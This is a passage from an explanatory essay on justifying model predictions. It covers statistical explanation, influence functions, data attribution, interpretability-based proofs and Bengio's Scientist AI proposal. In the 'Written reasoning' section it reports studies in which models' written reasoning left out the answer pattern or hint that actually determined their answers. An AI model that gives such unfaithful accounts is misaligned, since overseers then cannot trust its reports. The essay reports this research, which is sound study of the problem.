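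For a case with all hundred features, we can derive that the model's probability is at least 0.99, but the derivation needs 92 premises. Any 92 of the hundred features are enough, so there are about 186 billion derivations and no reason to prefer any one of them. Removing a single feature lowers the probability only from 0.9933 to 0.9930. In the case of John's twenty friends, each derivation was improbable but complete in itself, whereas here even ten features together give the conclusion a probability of only 0.62.

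A predicate that counts true features would shorten the rule to "the probability is at least 0.99 if at least 92 of the features are true". But this only restates the regression's arithmetic, and applying the rule to a case still requires 92 facts.

Some predictions have short derivations. If one feature added 5 to the log-odds and the others added almost nothing, a single premise would be enough. Whether a short derivation exists therefore depends on the model and the case, and a better method of searching for rules does not help when there is none.

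A network's output can always be derived, because it follows by arithmetic from the input and parameters, as in the small regression on red and blue cars. For a large network, this derivation has billions of steps. A bigger problem than the length is that if we count the parameters as background knowledge, every output follows from it, including the wrong ones. As in the small regression, none of the premises about the parameters is a claim about trains.

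### Whether a high probability explains anything

Philosophers of science have argued over whether we can explain an event by showing that it was highly probable. In the 1960s, Carl Hempel proposed that we can. In Hempel's best-known example, most people with a streptococcus infection recover quickly if they take penicillin. John Jones had the infection and took penicillin. These premises make it very probable that Jones recovered quickly, and Hempel held that this argument explains the recovery.

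But suppose Jones had a strain that resists penicillin, and few people with that strain recover quickly. We can then argue from premises that are also true that Jones very probably did *not* recover quickly. Hempel called this problem the *ambiguity* of statistical explanation. It can't arise in ordinary logic, where true premises never entail contradictory conclusions.

Hempel's solution was the *requirement of maximal specificity*. Roughly, an explanation has to place the case in the narrowest class that current knowledge shows to be relevant. If we know about the resistant strain, we can't use the recovery rate for all patients. So a statistical explanation, unlike a deductive one with true premises, is good only relative to what people know at the time.

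Wesley Salmon replied in the early 1970s that a high probability is neither sufficient nor necessary for an explanation. Most people who take vitamin C for a cold recover within a week, but so do most people who don't take it, so the vitamin doesn't explain the recovery. Only people with untreated syphilis develop the disease paresis, and most of them never do, yet the syphilis helps to explain the cases that occur.

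For Salmon, an explanation is a list rather than an argument. It gives the factors that change the probability of the event, and the probability for each combination of them. The list is complete when no further factor would change the probability. It includes factors that made the event less likely, which a derivation normally leaves out.

Probabilistic logic programs are closer to Hempel's account of explanation, and regressions are closer to Salmon's. For Hempel, the hundred features together could explain why a case is positive, but ten of them could not, because they make it only 62% likely. For Salmon, the explanation is the whole list of features, because each one raises the odds by about 5%. A statistical model therefore does better as an explanation on Salmon's account, but the explanation is no shorter. Salmon later concluded that statistical relevance isn't enough without causes.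 A regression can rely on features that are relevant but not causes, for instance when it uses matches to predict who smokes.

### How training on an example changed the model

Whether a training example follows from what is known about the subject is a separate question from how training on it changed the model. A true sentence may follow from basic physiology but have almost no effect on a model already trained on a hundred like it. Training on a false sentence may change the model's answers even though the sentence doesn't follow from anything we know.

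*Influence functions* address the second question. They estimate how the *loss*, a measure of the model's error, would change for some output if we removed one training example and trained the model again. Retraining once per example would take far too long, so the method uses the trained model's *gradients*, which show how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. For a training example z and a test case q, the formula is:

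influence of z on q = g(q) × H⁻¹ × g(z)

Here g(z) and g(q) are the gradients of the loss on z and q. The *Hessian* H describes how curved the average training loss is, and therefore how far the parameters would move. Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives the estimated increase in the loss on q if z were removed.

For example, suppose a model has a single parameter, its guess for the weight of any train. The training examples weigh 1, 2, 3 and 6 tonnes, and the loss is half the squared error. The best guess is the average, 3, and H is 1. We want to estimate how much removing the six-tonne train would increase the loss on another six-tonne train. Both gradients are 3 − 6 = −3, so the influence is 9, and the estimated increase is 9/4 = 2.25. If we actually remove the train, the guess falls to 2 and the loss rises from 4.5 to 8, an increase of 3.5. The estimate is poor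 because we removed a quarter of the data. With a thousand copies of each train, removing one six-tonne train increases the loss by about 0.00225, close to the estimate.

Large neural networks break the method's assumptions in other ways. The formula requires training to have reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier, and the loss may be flat or curve downward in some directions. The Hessian is also too large to compute exactly. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets a score as the model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a direct prediction of how the model would behave without it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or removing data from language models.

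Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used retraining in *Under the Influence* to test whether the highest-scoring sentences are relevant. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then retrained them without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. For the main test, they used only questions that the original model got right and the retrained one got wrong. They then counted how many of the ten most influential sentences for each question contained the pattern or fact.

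The results varied widely. To learn that "There are few cars" is correct and "There are all cars" is not, the model needs sentences with the same pattern, and these made up to 86% of the top ten sentences. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the share was at most 30% in the largest model, although many of the other sentences were related, such as "The boy hurt his knee". For facts, the share was at most 35%. Many of the top sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two places.

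Many of the facts a model learns may not depend on any small set of training sentences. The model trained on Wikipedia had learned roughly 660 facts that were well supported in its data. When the researchers removed the supporting sentences, only 261 of those facts were lost. The model could have inferred the others from related facts or guessed them by choosing common answers.

Some failures come from how the methods compute their scores. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as that a certain function always returns the same value. They therefore knew exactly which documents had taught the model each fact. They measured recall, the share of a fact's N documents that a method ranks among its top N. As the number of documents per fact rose from one to fifty, recall fell from 0.70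 to 0.45 for EK-FAC, a common way to approximate the Hessian, and from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK.

TRAK is a less compute-intensive substitute for *datamodels*, which require training many models on random subsets of the data and fitting a regression to their outputs. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the two methods gave results of similar quality in earlier tests.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss. When the model assigns probability p to a token, the usual loss is −log p, and its gradient contains the factor 1 − p. When p is 0.99, this factor removes 99% of the signal. Trained models are often most confident about the tokens that state a fact, so these tokens barely count. Using a loss without this factor and scoring only the most influential tokens raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one test, recall rose from 0.01 to 1.

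These results suggest that influence scores help find relevant training data but need checking, ideally by retraining. Even an exact score would not be a justification, because it measures how much an example changed the model, not whether the example is true.

### Proofs built from a network's internals

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a middle way between rules fitted to a network's outputs and a derivation with one step for every parameter. The researchers trained 151 small transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. By examining the parameters, they found that a network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives the number that is one less, then copies the number that gets the most attention.

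They used this discovery to shorten proofs of how accurate each network is over all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the attention and copying parts separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how each part works | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks' real accuracy is 99.92% in every row. The guarantee falls because the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the parameters, which Gross and colleagues call "structureless errors". A short proof has to assume these errors combine in the worst way, even if they mostly cancel out in practice.

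This approach avoids the main weakness of fidelity. If the researchers have misunderstood the network, the proof is still valid but guarantees less. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends grading explanations by such proofs, since a good explanation should give a strong guarantee with a short proof.

Later work extends the idea to other networks and guarantees. Hadad and colleagues look for *circuits*, small parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour. For image-recognition networks, they prove that the circuit's output stays close to the whole network's throughout a region around each input. Other methods usually test a circuit only on a sample of inputs, and a tiny change to one of them can make the circuit and the network disagree. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes proofs in two parts. The first shows that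 a simplified network has the required property, and the second shows that the property carries over to the original.

All these proofs need an exact statement of what to prove. "The largest of four numbers" has an exact definition, but nobody can write one for most labels people want a network to learn, such as "pedestrian".

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can look like a derivation. One way to check it is to ask whether the steps support the answer. This check doesn't depend on how the model produced the steps, so a valid proof passes even if the model copied it.

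One can also ask whether a model's written explanation reflects the computation that led to its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in 2023 by arranging the sample questions in a prompt so that the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and they wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, but the experiments show that a convincing written argument can leave out what determined the answer. The text is still useful evidence, since the models did sometimes mention the hint, but a factor it doesn't mention may still have affected the answer.

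### Explaining data by explicit statements

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to change how models learn, so that they explain their training data with explicit statements. He calls this research programme "Scientist AI" in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025). It would use much the same text as current language models, but only statements known to be true, such as proved theorems, would appear as facts. Everything else, including claims in scientific papers, would appear in the form "someone wrote that X".

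The model would then learn to estimate the probability of any statement, given other statements and the data. If someone wrote that the Earth is flat, possible explanations could include that the Earth is flat or that the writer belongs to a group with false beliefs. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio says that training would force the model to assign a probability to a claim whenever it explains why someone made it. Users could then ask what is true as well as what a person would write.

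Bengio's proposal resembles probabilistic logic programming, in which uncertain statements also explain the examples. But a logic program connects a cause to its effect with a rule that a reader can inspect, while Bengio's proposal uses a neural network to estimate the connection, and that estimate may depend on many small factors within the network.

Bengio argues that with enough data and computing power, the model's confident claims would be true, although it might still withhold things it knows. For uncertain events, the guarantee would apply to claims about probabilities, such as "the probability of harm is between 0.90 and 0.95". But the result concerns the limit of unlimited data, and any real model will fall short of that limit.

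When asked what might go wrong, Bengio said that the statements inside the model could drift from their ordinary meanings. In this kind of reasoning shortcut, a statement such as "the Earth is flat" would help to predict the data but stand for something else. Bengio thinks this is unlikely but can't rule it out, and suggests tests that compare how the model and an ordinary language model use language.

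### Safety properties of learned rules and networks

Learned logic programs already have some of the properties that these methods are meant to give neural networks. A programmer can add a safety requirement to the background knowledge as a clause, and a learner that treats this knowledge as certain will reject any hypothesis that contradicts it. In neural networks, a requirement usually becomes a penalty during training, so the trained network may violate it if doing so improves results elsewhere. Logic learners that allow for noise or probabilities can also violate requirements, and many requirements are hard to write in logic, such as those based on values, which people disagree about and apply differently in different situations.

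A finished logic program can also be easier to check than a neural network. To check whether a set of rules sends every train with a short red car east, we can add an imaginary train with a short red car and no other known properties, then try to derive that it goes east. If the derivation succeeds, the result holds for all such trains, not just a sample. Checking is hard in the worst case for both logic programs and neural networks, but for many simple programs it takes only a few steps. If the check fails, a programmer can remove or change a clause, whereas a network usually has no single parameter to change.

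It is less clear whether learned rules are more robust than neural networks. Renaming the objects or repeating an example doesn't change what the rules have to explain, but changing a single label can lead to a completely different hypothesis. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lists sensitivity to noise as one of the field's main problems. Neural networks usually tolerate a few wrong labels, but a carefully chosen change to an image can change their output even if it is too small for people to notice.

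The biggest disadvantage of logic programs is that they need data that is already symbolic. Neural networks have overtaken them even in areas where they once did well, such as chemistry. Using a network to turn images or text into facts lets logic programs handle more problems, but it loses much of their safety advantage, because anyone who checks the rules must still trust the facts the network produces.
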